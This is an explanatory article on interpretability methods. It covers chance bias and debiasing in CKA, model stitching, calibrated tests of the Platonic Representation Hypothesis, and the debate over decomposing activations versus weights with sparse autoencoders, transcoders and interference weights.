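The chance score is 0.5 when the layers have as many units as there are inputs. With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.11 for layers of 128 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192 units.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use a nearly identical formula that also covers layers of different widths. For n inputs and layers of d₁ and d₂ units, the chance score is √[d₁/(n + d₁) × d₂/(n + d₂)]. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 units with others that had between 10 and 250,000 units, a range over which the formula's chance score rises from 0.07 to 0.71. Trained layers usually have lower chance scores than the formula gives when d is the number of units. Their activations vary mostly along a few directions,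 so the effective d is roughly the number of those directions.

The chance similarity comes mostly from each input's dot product with itself. This is always positive, and for random activations it is about d in both tables of dot products between inputs. Multiplying these n pairs of matching entries and adding up the results gives about nd², which is nearly the whole numerator because the products of the other entries mostly cancel.

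Debiased CKA removes the effect by setting the diagonal of each table to zero and changing how it subtracts averages. Each remaining entry a becomes

```
a − (row total + column total) / (n − 2) + grand total / ((n − 1)(n − 2))
```

The rest of the calculation is the same, but scores can now be as low as −1. For the four pictures in the previous section, linear CKA falls from 0.22 to −0.32. The negative score means the two layers agree less than unrelated layers do on average, although four inputs are far too few to conclude much from it.

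Kornblith and colleagues included this correction in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers have continued to publish results without it. The problem is especially serious in neuroscience, where scans are expensive and each contains many values. Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with brain scans of three people viewing 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were paired with the right images than when the scans were shuffled. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly paired ones. It also showed that early visual areas are most similar to early layers, a known pattern that ordinary CKA had hidden.

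The size of a brain area can also distort such comparisons. In these scans, the primary visual cortex had 997 values per image on average, and a face area in the left hemisphere had 112. If the values were independent noise, the visual cortex's chance score with any layer would be about twice the face area's.

Even when bias is small, a score can vary with the choice of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which emphasises small distances, still varied slightly more with 30,000. Storing a wide layer's activations for that many images takes a lot of memory, so Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith averaged HSIC values from small batches in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020). Small batches increase chance similarity, so this approach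 needs a debiased estimate.

### Inputs and units that dominate the score

Because CKA multiplies variances, a few inputs with very large activations can determine most of the score. Suppose two unrelated layers of 10 units process 1,000 inputs. Their CKA is about 0.01 by chance. If the same ten inputs have activations ten times as large as the rest in both layers, and their activation vectors all point the same way within each layer, CKA rises to about 0.77, though the layers still have nothing in common for the other 990 inputs. Debiasing helps little, because the ten inputs are similar to one another as well as to themselves.

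Shifting those ten inputs in only one of two identical layers instead lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.28. If all ten are dogs and the shift moves them further from the cars, a classifier that separates dogs from cars will still give the same answers.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied how sensitive CKA is to moving a subset of the inputs. They also altered representations to change the CKA score while preserving what the network does. They conclude that this is often easy, and call for caution in using such measures.

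Dominant inputs also help explain "block structure", the long runs of consecutive layers with very similar representations that Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found in large networks. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), they traced the blocks to a small group of images that share simple statistics and dominate the activations. The layers in a block have nearly the same first principal component, which these images largely determine, so the similarity doesn't by itself show that the layers do little.

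The dominant images can differ between networks trained from different random starts, so the blocks in one network may not resemble those in another. Blocks form early in training, but the images that produce them keep changing. The similarity within a block is therefore real, but it may reveal little about how the layers represent most images, so such findings are worth checking without CKA. Kornblith and colleagues did this by training linear classifiers on the layers of their 66-layer network.

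Units that carry only noise can lower CKA between layers that represent the same things. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to solve a task differently from a reference network. They considered penalising similarity to the reference network during training, but realised that a network could keep the reference solution and avoid a CKA penalty by adding irrelevant activity.

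Suppose layer X represents k variables, and layer Y represents the same k variables but also has many units of strong random noise. Because of the noise, each input's representation in Y is similar only to itself. Qian and Pehlevan show that, for n inputs, linear CKA then can't be much above √(k/n). With 10 variables and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1, about what the formula for chance similarity gives. But a linear regression can predict X perfectly from Y. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network's activations predicted the reference network's, which extra noisy units can't reduce.

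### Using one network's activations in another

If a similarity score is a good guide to function, layers with a high score should be able to do the same job. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, tested this by model stitching:

1. Run an image through the first part of network A.
2. Multiply the activations by a matrix and add a constant to each channel, in the same way at every position in the image.
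3. Feed the result into the remaining layers of network B.
4. Train only the matrix and constants, so that the combined network's answers match B's.

Most of the experiments stitched together networks that had the same architecture but different random starts. With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the combined network was nearly as accurate as network B when stitched at most of the layers. The worst result was 80% of B's accuracy, when the networks were joined after the first convolutional layer. Wider networks did better, which fits the earlier finding that they learn more similar representations.

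CKA poorly predicted how well the stitched network performed. Csiszárik and colleagues started from the matrix that brought A's activations as close as possible to B's, then trained it to improve the stitched network's answers. In a ten-layer network, this training improved the answers but lowered the CKA between the transformed activations and B's own.

In another experiment, the researchers stitched a network to itself and penalised CKA between the activations before and after the stitching layer. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. Stitched pairs of separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that a network can use the activations either. CKA ignores rotations, so rotated activations get a perfect score against the originals, but feeding them directly into the next layer would usually ruin the network's answers.

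Stitching is also an imperfect test of similarity, because a poor result may mean only that training failed to find a good matrix. Even a good result shows only that B can use A's activations, not that A uses them in the same way. Csiszárik and colleagues lost surprisingly little accuracy even when they stitched a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of celebrities. They also cite Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), who successfully stitched very different architectures, such as a transformer and a ResNet. If most pairs of good networks pass, the test reveals little about which pairs are most alike.

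Other work has evaluated many indexes at once, including *ReSi* and the statistical tests of Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021). Klabunde and colleagues found that no index was best overall in such evaluations, so a claim about similarity is more convincing if several indexes and a test of function, such as stitching, support it.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim based on similarity scores. It proposes that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are like shadows of a deeper reality.

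One study compared vision and language models using captioned photographs. A vision model processed each photograph, a language model processed its caption, and a similarity index compared the two models' representations. Language models that performed better at language tasks tended to have representations more like those of vision models.

One of their indexes was mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN). For each input, it finds the k closest other inputs in each representation and computes the share that appear in both lists:

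```
mKNN = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)
```

For the four pictures in the previous section, mKNN with k = 1 is 0, because no picture has the same nearest neighbour in X and Y. Chance similarity is much less of a problem for mKNN, because two unrelated representations share k/(n − 1) of their neighbours on average, however many units they have. With n = 1,024 inputs and k = 10, this fraction is about 0.01.

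### Correcting for width and depth

More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and either property can raise a similarity score by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* whether this could explain the apparent convergence. Width has an effect because, as derived above, the chance score for CKA grows with the number of units when the number of inputs is fixed.

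Deeper models can get a higher similarity score by chance, because researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 10-layer models have 100 pairs, while a 25-layer model and a 40-layer model have 1,000. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 would average 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so their scores aren't independent and the real increase is smaller.

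Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity score.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that photographs no longer match their captions, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 200.
4. Find a threshold that only about 5% of all these scores exceed.
5. Compute the calibrated score:

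```
calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (maximum possible score − threshold)
```

Negative results become zero. If the threshold is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

The four pictures show why shuffling works. The rows of Y can be ordered in 24 ways, and linear CKA with X averages 0.41 across them. The correct order scores 0.22, and half of the 24 orders score at least that high, so there is no evidence that the two layers are related.

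To compare whole models, the method applies each shuffle to every layer of one model and records the highest score over all pairs of layers. It then compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum isn't enough, because searching more pairs still tends to produce a higher maximum by chance.

Gröger and colleagues first checked the method on random data. Raw CKA rose with the number of units, and the maximum score rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, while the calibrated scores stayed near zero. When they added a shared signal, the method detected stronger signals more often. The results for CKA closely matched those of existing debiasing formulas, but shuffling, unlike them, works for any index.

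They then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, using 1,024 photographs with captions and 204 pairs of models. The table shows the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's performance:

| Index | Before calibration | After calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
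| CKNNA, another neighbourhood index | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

The trend largely disappeared for indexes that depend on distances or dot products between all the inputs, including SVCCA, but remained for indexes that depend only on which inputs are neighbours. Comparing language models with video models gave a similar result, although mKNN rose clearly only for the two larger video models.

CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends mainly on distances between nearby inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. So the models' representations increasingly match in which inputs are close together, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues call this convergence on neighbours the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle, Plato's student.

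They say that their result "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis. That seems fair, since the original evidence included mKNN and that part held up. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, because two models that agreed on the whole arrangement of inputs would also agree on the neighbours. But models can agree on the neighbours without agreeing on the whole arrangement, so the surviving claim is considerably weaker than convergence on a single shared representation.

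The evidence against global convergence isn't conclusive either. A correlation of 0.45 is much lower than 0.86 but isn't zero. Some of the models had up to eight times as many units as inputs. At that ratio, the formula gives a chance CKA of 0.89, which leaves little room for real similarity to raise the score. Repeating the test with many more inputs than units would help.

Calibration also tests only whether a score is higher than it would be for unrelated representations. Two vision models could pass this test because images with similar pixels stay close together in both, even if the models had learned nothing else in common. Gröger and colleagues cite a method by Cui and colleagues (2022) that uses regression to remove the effect of similarity between inputs. Such similarity is less of a concern when one model processes photographs and the other processes text.

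### Neighbours, trees and distances

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once. mKNN uses only which inputs are close together, not their exact distances, while CKA compares numerical similarities across all inputs. The trend might therefore have disappeared for CKA because it uses numerical similarities, rather than because it covers all inputs.

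To separate these explanations, they needed an index that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances, so they used minimum spanning trees. A spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the shortest total length. The index is the share of links that the two representations' trees have in common. Trees from unrelated representations share only about two links on average, however many inputs there are.

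After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with model size. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length. After putting the distances in both models on a common scale, the weight is

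```
weight = exp(−|log(distance in X) − log(distance in Y)| / τ)
```

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the unweighted score remained on average:

| τ | mKNN | Spanning tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
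| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights are bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. More informatively, similarity also rose less with model size, for both neighbours and trees. They found the same pattern for video and text. This supports their view that the main difference is between agreeing on which inputs are related and agreeing on distances. Scale mattered mostly in the strictest test (τ = 0.0001), where 89.7% of pairs still had a significant mKNN score but only 40.2% had a significant spanning-tree score.

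However, a minimum spanning tree also depends heavily on local structure. If all the distances are different, the tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, even though two inputs that are each other's nearest neighbour share one. Two models that agreed only on nearest neighbours would therefore have a large overlap. This may partly explain why the tree scores and mKNN had a rank correlation of 0.968. A stronger test would count only the links that join distant groups of inputs. You and colleagues say that other kinds of global structure may behave differently.

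### When networks have to be alike

*Contravariance Theory* (summer 2026) examines when networks that solve the same task must have similar representations. Its main idea is that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. The paper distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear map (plus constants) turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match except for their scale.

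The first theorem is that weak alignment at two consecutive layers implies strong alignment of the units that the task uses. The function max(0, z) has a kink at zero, where a unit starts to fire. If the unit affects the next layer, the kink appears there too, and a linear map can't remove it. The other network must have a kink at the same inputs, so it must have a matching unit. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80% of the units must match.

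A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at the final layer and neither has redundant units, their earlier layers must also match, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Approximate versions of the theory cover networks that are only nearly aligned.

These conclusions depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. Trained networks often have units they don't need. *Contravariance Theory* leaves for future work whether real networks are minimal enough and whether training avoids the exceptional weights. In transformers, the unit-by-unit result applies inside the attention and feed-forward parts but not to the residual stream. The theorems concern networks that solve the same task, so they don't directly explain why a model trained on photographs should resemble one trained on text.

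Even when the theorems apply, two matching networks can have a low CKA. In the four-picture example, having nine copies of a unit has the same effect on CKA as tripling its activations. If one layer had nine copies of the object unit and one colour unit, and another had one object unit and nine copies of the colour unit, their CKA would be only 0.22, although both contain the same two kinds of unit and linear regression would give them a perfect score.

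The theory therefore predicts that, among networks that perform well, regression scores track behaviour better than CKA or RSA. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but the paper presenting the theory argues that it doesn't apply to many of the networks in that study because they had random filters and performed poorly. The prediction still needs to be tested on networks that all perform well.

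## Why do some researchers prefer weights to activations?

All the methods so far start from the activations of one unit or a whole layer. Activations depend on both the network and the data, and it can be hard to tell which of the two a pattern comes from. Some researchers prefer to start from the weights mainly for this reason. They argue that decomposing a layer's activations yields features of the activations, which may not be the features the network uses in its computation.

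Features of the activations are the ones that describe a layer's activations most concisely, for example in the fewest bits. Features of the model are the ones that make the whole network's computation simplest to describe. If we draw a graph with a node for each feature and a link wherever one feature helps to compute another, the features of the model are those that give the fewest links and divide the graph most cleanly into parts that do different things.

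The argument applies to single units, principal components and ordinary sparse autoencoders, because none of them takes into account how later layers use the activations. Critics support the argument with four examples.

### Four ways to find the wrong features

In the first example, the data have a pattern that the network does not use. Suppose a network adds two inputs, x and y, and y equals x² in all the available data. The inputs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a curve, and so do the activations of any layer that passes them on. A sparse autoencoder could learn one entry for each stretch of the curve, such as "inputs near (2, 4)". Each entry would have a clear description but would correspond to nothing in the network, which would add 2 and 100 in the same way.

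Real data contain far more relationships than a network can learn to use, and many of them remain in the activations. Explaining a layer's activations completely could therefore be harder than explaining the network. The results would also depend on the data, and the critics report that autoencoders learn very different features from different datasets. Similarly, the top sentences for the BERT unit changed topic from one collection to another.

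In the second example, the network does use the curve, but divides it differently from the autoencoder. The critics found a curve of this kind in GPT-2 small, where it represents a token's position in the text. Suppose there are 1,000 positions and the autoencoder learns 500 entries, each covering two of them. The network might use 100 directions, one for each of the first 50 positions and 50 more that each cover 19 positions. The autoencoder's entries would then be too coarse for the first 50 positions and finer than necessary for the rest. The activations alone don't show which positions later layers treat differently.

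The third example involves red and blue squares and circles. Suppose the network represents colour and shape separately, in four perpendicular directions of length one, and later layers read each property on its own. A red square's activations are the sum of the red and square directions, which has a length of √2. An autoencoder with four entries could learn either of these dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Entries active for a red square | Sparsity penalty |
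| --- | --- | --- |
| Red, blue, square, circle | Red (1), square (1) | 2 |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | Red square (1.41) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries can rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty favours the one with combined entries. Changing the penalty's strength doesn't help, because the combined entries do better at any setting that leaves them active. The "yellow" entry in the earlier colour example had the same cause, but the autoencoder needed an extra entry there, whereas the dictionaries here are the same size.

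Sparsity sometimes favours separate entries for colour and shape over entries for their combinations. If a scene contained three colours and three shapes in all nine combinations, a dictionary of combinations would need nine active entries, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes would need only six. But the network might use the combinations even then, so the sparser dictionary may not match the features the network uses.

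The fourth example is a network that uses ten hidden units to approximate x². One way to do it, for x between 0 and 10, is

```
h_k = max(0, x − k)    for k = 0, 1, 2, ..., 9
output = h_0 + 2 × (h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_9)
```

For x = 3, the first three activations are 3, 2 and 1 and the rest are 0, so the output is 3 + 2 × (2 + 1) = 9. For x = 3.5, the output is 12.5, close to the correct 12.25.

The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activations, (1, 2, 2, ..., 2), and moving perpendicular to it doesn't change the output. The activations don't single out this direction. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 10, their first principal component gives the last unit less than a tenth of the first unit's weight, because the last unit rarely fires. The direction that determines the output gives the last unit twice the first unit's weight.

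Anyone who looks at the output weights here will find the right direction immediately. Finding it would be much harder in a layer where 40,000 units compute 80,000 such functions, with ten units for each. Every unit would then contribute to 20 functions on average, and the ten-dimensional spaces would overlap. A decomposition of the activations could return many directions that look interpretable because they are related to one of the functions, but that later layers don't use.

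### Interpretable features in untrained networks

If interpretable features can come from the data, they should also appear in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of five versions of each model:

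- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
- a model with every weight replaced by a random number, with the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
- a model with random weights but the trained model's token embeddings
- a control, in which every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared

A language model described 100 sampled entries from each autoencoder, based on the texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether marked tokens activated that entry.

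The control scored close to chance, but the other random models often scored almost as well as the trained one, especially among the larger models. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare. If an embedding is a sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by random weights gives a sum of the same features in new directions. A word such as "trainers" can therefore have its own direction in every layer of an untrained model. The control has no such directions because its embeddings keep changing.

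The features did differ between trained and random models. In the random models, entries tended to fire for one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", and this didn't change much with depth. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and one had a description about economic development. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders capture nothing of what a network learns in training, and they cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. But their result does show that an accurate description of an entry isn't evidence that the network learned the feature.

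An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the features behind them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, while the other three recovered almost none. The experiment involved no network that could use the features differently, so these failures are a separate problem from the one in the four examples.

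### Features with little variance

A network can also rely on features that hardly show up in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones, each with its own output. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. The networks learned both perfectly.

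Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation biases* that the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%. When they kept only the two largest principal components, the network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Someone who plotted only the first two would see two neat clusters and might conclude that the network computes only the easy property.

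The hard property was just as important to the network's answers. Shifting the activations along its direction flipped every answer about it without affecting the answers about the easy property, and the shift needed was smaller than for the easy property. Because the network has only two outputs, only two directions in this layer can affect its answers, and the output weights give both of them directly.

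The bias has at least two causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and there are more ways to compute a hard feature, which spreads its variance over more directions. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Some ResNets were exceptions, representing shape more strongly than colour even though colour was easier to learn.

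Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders will inherit the bias, because their training rewards them for rebuilding as much of the variance as possible. They didn't test this, but a simple calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a feature adds a length of a to the activations, the autoencoder has a matching entry with value f, and the sparsity penalty has a weight of 2. The loss is

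```
(a − f)² + 2f
```

which is lowest at f = a − 1. If the easy feature has a length of 3, its entry will be 2. If the hard feature has a length of 1, its entry will be 0, so the autoencoder gains nothing by representing it, even if half of the network's answers depend on it.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. In a comparison using representational similarity analysis, two networks that computed hard features scored as less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones.

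A computation need not produce activations that people can interpret. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so anyone who recorded the intermediate values would see only encrypted ones. Homomorphic encryption is probably too slow for networks to learn in practice, and Lampinen and colleagues still consider activations useful because the easy features they reveal do affect behaviour. But they worry that studying activations may never give a complete account of a network's computation.

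### Can interventions settle it?

Defenders of activation-based methods reply that you can check whether a network uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the output. This check works well for some of the examples. If a method identified one of the nine unused directions in the x² network as a feature, moving the activations along that direction would not change the output, so you could discard it.

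However, a feature can pass this test even if the network doesn't compute with it. Setting h_1 to zero when x = 3 lowers the output from 9 to 5, which shows that the unit matters but not that the ten units together compute a square. Similarly, removing a "red square" feature would affect any computation that uses the colour red, even if the network has no separate feature for red squares. Researchers can also only test features that somebody has already found. If principal components or an autoencoder missed the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' network, nobody would know to intervene on it.

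Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions can do well in such tests. They trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B while holding some of their parts at or near random values. One test used the entries to edit facts. For example, copying some of the entries for "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. Ordinary autoencoders scored about 0.72, and those whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73.

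The directions could still change a good deal during training, however, because each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A unit vector can do that while having a perpendicular part of length 0.6. With fixed random directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The test also trains a selector that decides which entries to copy, so it may succeed by combining many entries that mean little on their own. A successful edit therefore shows that the autoencoder can be used to control the model, but is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own features.

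### Transcoders

Another response is to use information about later computation when looking for the features. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this with transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activations. For a feed-forward layer with input x, a transcoder computes

```
z = max(0, E x + c)
predicted output = D z + b
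training loss = |real output − predicted output|² + λ × (sum of the entries of z)
```

A transcoder uses nearly the same formulas as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to match the layer's output. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few active entries in place of many units.

This makes it easier to trace one feature's effect on another. If a sparse autoencoder finds a feature for Polish surnames before a feed-forward layer and another feature after it, the effect of one on the other passes through many units, and which of these fire depends on the input. An experiment on one sentence might show that the surname feature activates the later one, but not whether it always does, or whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the direct effect of entry i on entry j in a later layer's transcoder is

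```
contribution = z_i × (D_i · E_j)
```

where D_i is the direction that entry i adds to the residual stream and E_j is the direction that entry j reads. If their dot product is 0.5 and entry i has a value of 4, it adds 2 to the total that determines entry j. The value 4 depends on the text, but the 0.5 comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every input. Features can also affect each other through attention, which needs a further calculation.

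Researchers can also use weights to find what an entry responds to without running any text through the model. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the reading direction of an entry in the first layer of GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest values included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which showed that the entry responds to eastern European surnames.

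Transcoder entries seem to be about as easy to interpret as those of sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the method's developers looked at the top examples for 50 entries of each kind and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder entries and 38 autoencoder entries. Only six of the 41 seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 16 of the 38. The test was small and relied on top examples.

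Transcoders solve only some of the problems in the four examples. In the x² network, a transcoder would ignore the nine unused directions, since they don't affect the output, but it would still need several entries to build up the curve. If a layer only rotated the points (x, x²), a transcoder could still learn one entry per stretch of the curve, because that is a sparse way to describe both the input and the output. For the same reason, it could learn a single entry for "red square" instead of separate entries for "red" and "square".

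End-to-end sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty for changing the network's final output when their reconstruction replaces the original activations. This training rewards them less for representing patterns that the network ignores, but the sparsity penalty can still favour dictionary entries that combine features. Some researchers have also tried to make the features' effects on later layers sparse, and one of them reports that such training is brittle and hard to get right.

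The critics think these methods are a step in the right direction but also a concession, since a method that needs later layers to find the features isn't decomposing one layer in isolation. That seems right, but it makes the disagreement narrower than a choice between activations and weights. For example, a transcoder learns from activations, and researchers then analyse its weights.

### What weights leave out

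The weights determine everything the network does, including on inputs that nobody has tried, so researchers can use them to work out what a unit would respond to even if it never fires in the available data. But a network has far more weights than activations. AlexNet's first two fully connected layers have 4,096 activations each per image, and about 16.8 million weights connect them.

Weights also don't show what the inputs mean. The small network that computes |x1 − x2| would have the same weights whether its inputs were temperatures or bank balances. Someone who knew every weight in a classifier that separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it was safe to use without knowing what A and B are. This is less of a problem near the input of a language model, where each embedding belongs to a known token, as in the surname example, but people usually have to look at examples to interpret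 abstract features many layers later.

Features of the activations may be good enough for some purposes. If you want to know whether a model is representing a red square, it may not matter that the model stores the colour and the shape separately. Defenders of sparse autoencoders add that you can recover the effect of "red" by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle". Critics answer that you could also combine the effects of single units, which describe the activations without any error, and that nobody would need a decomposition if it were easy to piece the features together afterwards. They are also wary of using features of the activations for monitoring, because a feature with no clear causal role could mislead the people who rely on it.

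The critics acknowledge that their argument isn't conclusive. Their examples show that activation-based methods can find the wrong features, but not how often this happens in real networks.

Meanwhile, researchers have been able to study the largest models through their activations. They have trained sparse autoencoders on activations from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how each activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe the resulting set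 of representations as lying in a band of intermediate layers.

The Jacobian lens partly meets the critics' demand, since it selects directions by their effect on the output rather than by how much variance they explain. But it averages that effect over contexts, so an activation that made a word more likely in half of them and less likely by the same amount in the other half would have an average effect of zero.

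## How are weights interpreted, and what has that shown?

A weight is easiest to interpret when you already know what the units at both ends respond to. If one unit detects wheels and another detects cars, a positive weight between them means wheels count as evidence for a car. Researchers first traced computations this way in image classifiers, after using feature visualisation and photographs to identify what the units responded to. Later methods split the weights into parts that don't have to correspond to individual units.

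### Circuits in image classifiers

*Zoom In* (2020), an article in Distill, argues that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between units. It calls a group of features and the weights that connect them a "circuit". *Visualizing Weights* (2021), from the same series, compares weights to the instructions of a compiled program, which are hard to read but determine what the program does.

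One of the circuits in *Zoom In* detects cars. A car unit in GoogLeNet has strong connections to units in the previous layer for windows, car bodies and wheels. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each position, so the weights also show where in the filter each of these counts. For windows, they are positive at the top and negative at the bottom. For wheels, they are negative at the top and positive at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

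| Position in the filter | Weight from window unit | Weight from wheel unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

An upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. An overturned car gives −1 − 1 = −2, which max(0, z) turns into zero. You can therefore tell from these weights that the unit won't fire for an overturned car, even if you don't have a photograph of one.

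In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used what they had learned about GoogLeNet's curve detectors to set the weights of a new curve-detecting network by hand. This is a demanding test of their understanding, because a vague account of a circuit isn't enough to rebuild it.

The approach works best when each unit has one clear meaning. In the layer after the car unit, GoogLeNet spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, so a weight from one of those units might matter for cars, dogs or both.

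### Interference weights

One solution is to find the features first, for example with a transcoder, and then compute the weight from each feature to each later feature. But Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition makes many of these weights misleading, even if the features are correct.

The earlier example with three colours shows the problem. Two units store red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart, and a later layer recovers the colours. The weights from stored colours to recovered ones are:

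| | To red | To green | To blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From red | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| From green | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| From blue | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

If each colour had its own unit, the layer would need only the 1s. The −0.5s are interference weights, which exist only because three directions share two units. Adding red does lower the total for green, so someone who didn't know why might conclude that the network treats red as evidence against green.

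Olah and colleagues trained a similar network to pass 100 features through 20 units. Of the 10,000 weights between these features, only 100 connect a feature to itself. In a second network with a different random start, those 100 weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to the first network's. Earlier work on one-layer language models had found a similar pattern, which suggests that language models have interference weights too.

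Useful weights and interference weights can be the same size, so ignoring small weights doesn't separate them. A better test is to remove one weight at a time and see whether the network gets worse, but ten million features have 100 trillion weights between them, too many to test individually. Olah and colleagues therefore tried signs of usefulness that needed less computation, such as a weight's average effect on the feature it feeds into. In toy networks, these looked more promising for finding the most important weights than for finding all the useful ones.

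Olah and colleagues describe their work on interference weights as very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in its claims. It isn't clear that researchers can safely leave these weights out of a description of a network. Olah and colleagues think they probably matter less than other weights for AI alignment, but mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples. If that is right, a description without interference would be easier to read but would not explain some of the network's mistakes.

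Going back to single units doesn't avoid the problem, because they are polysemantic, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out.

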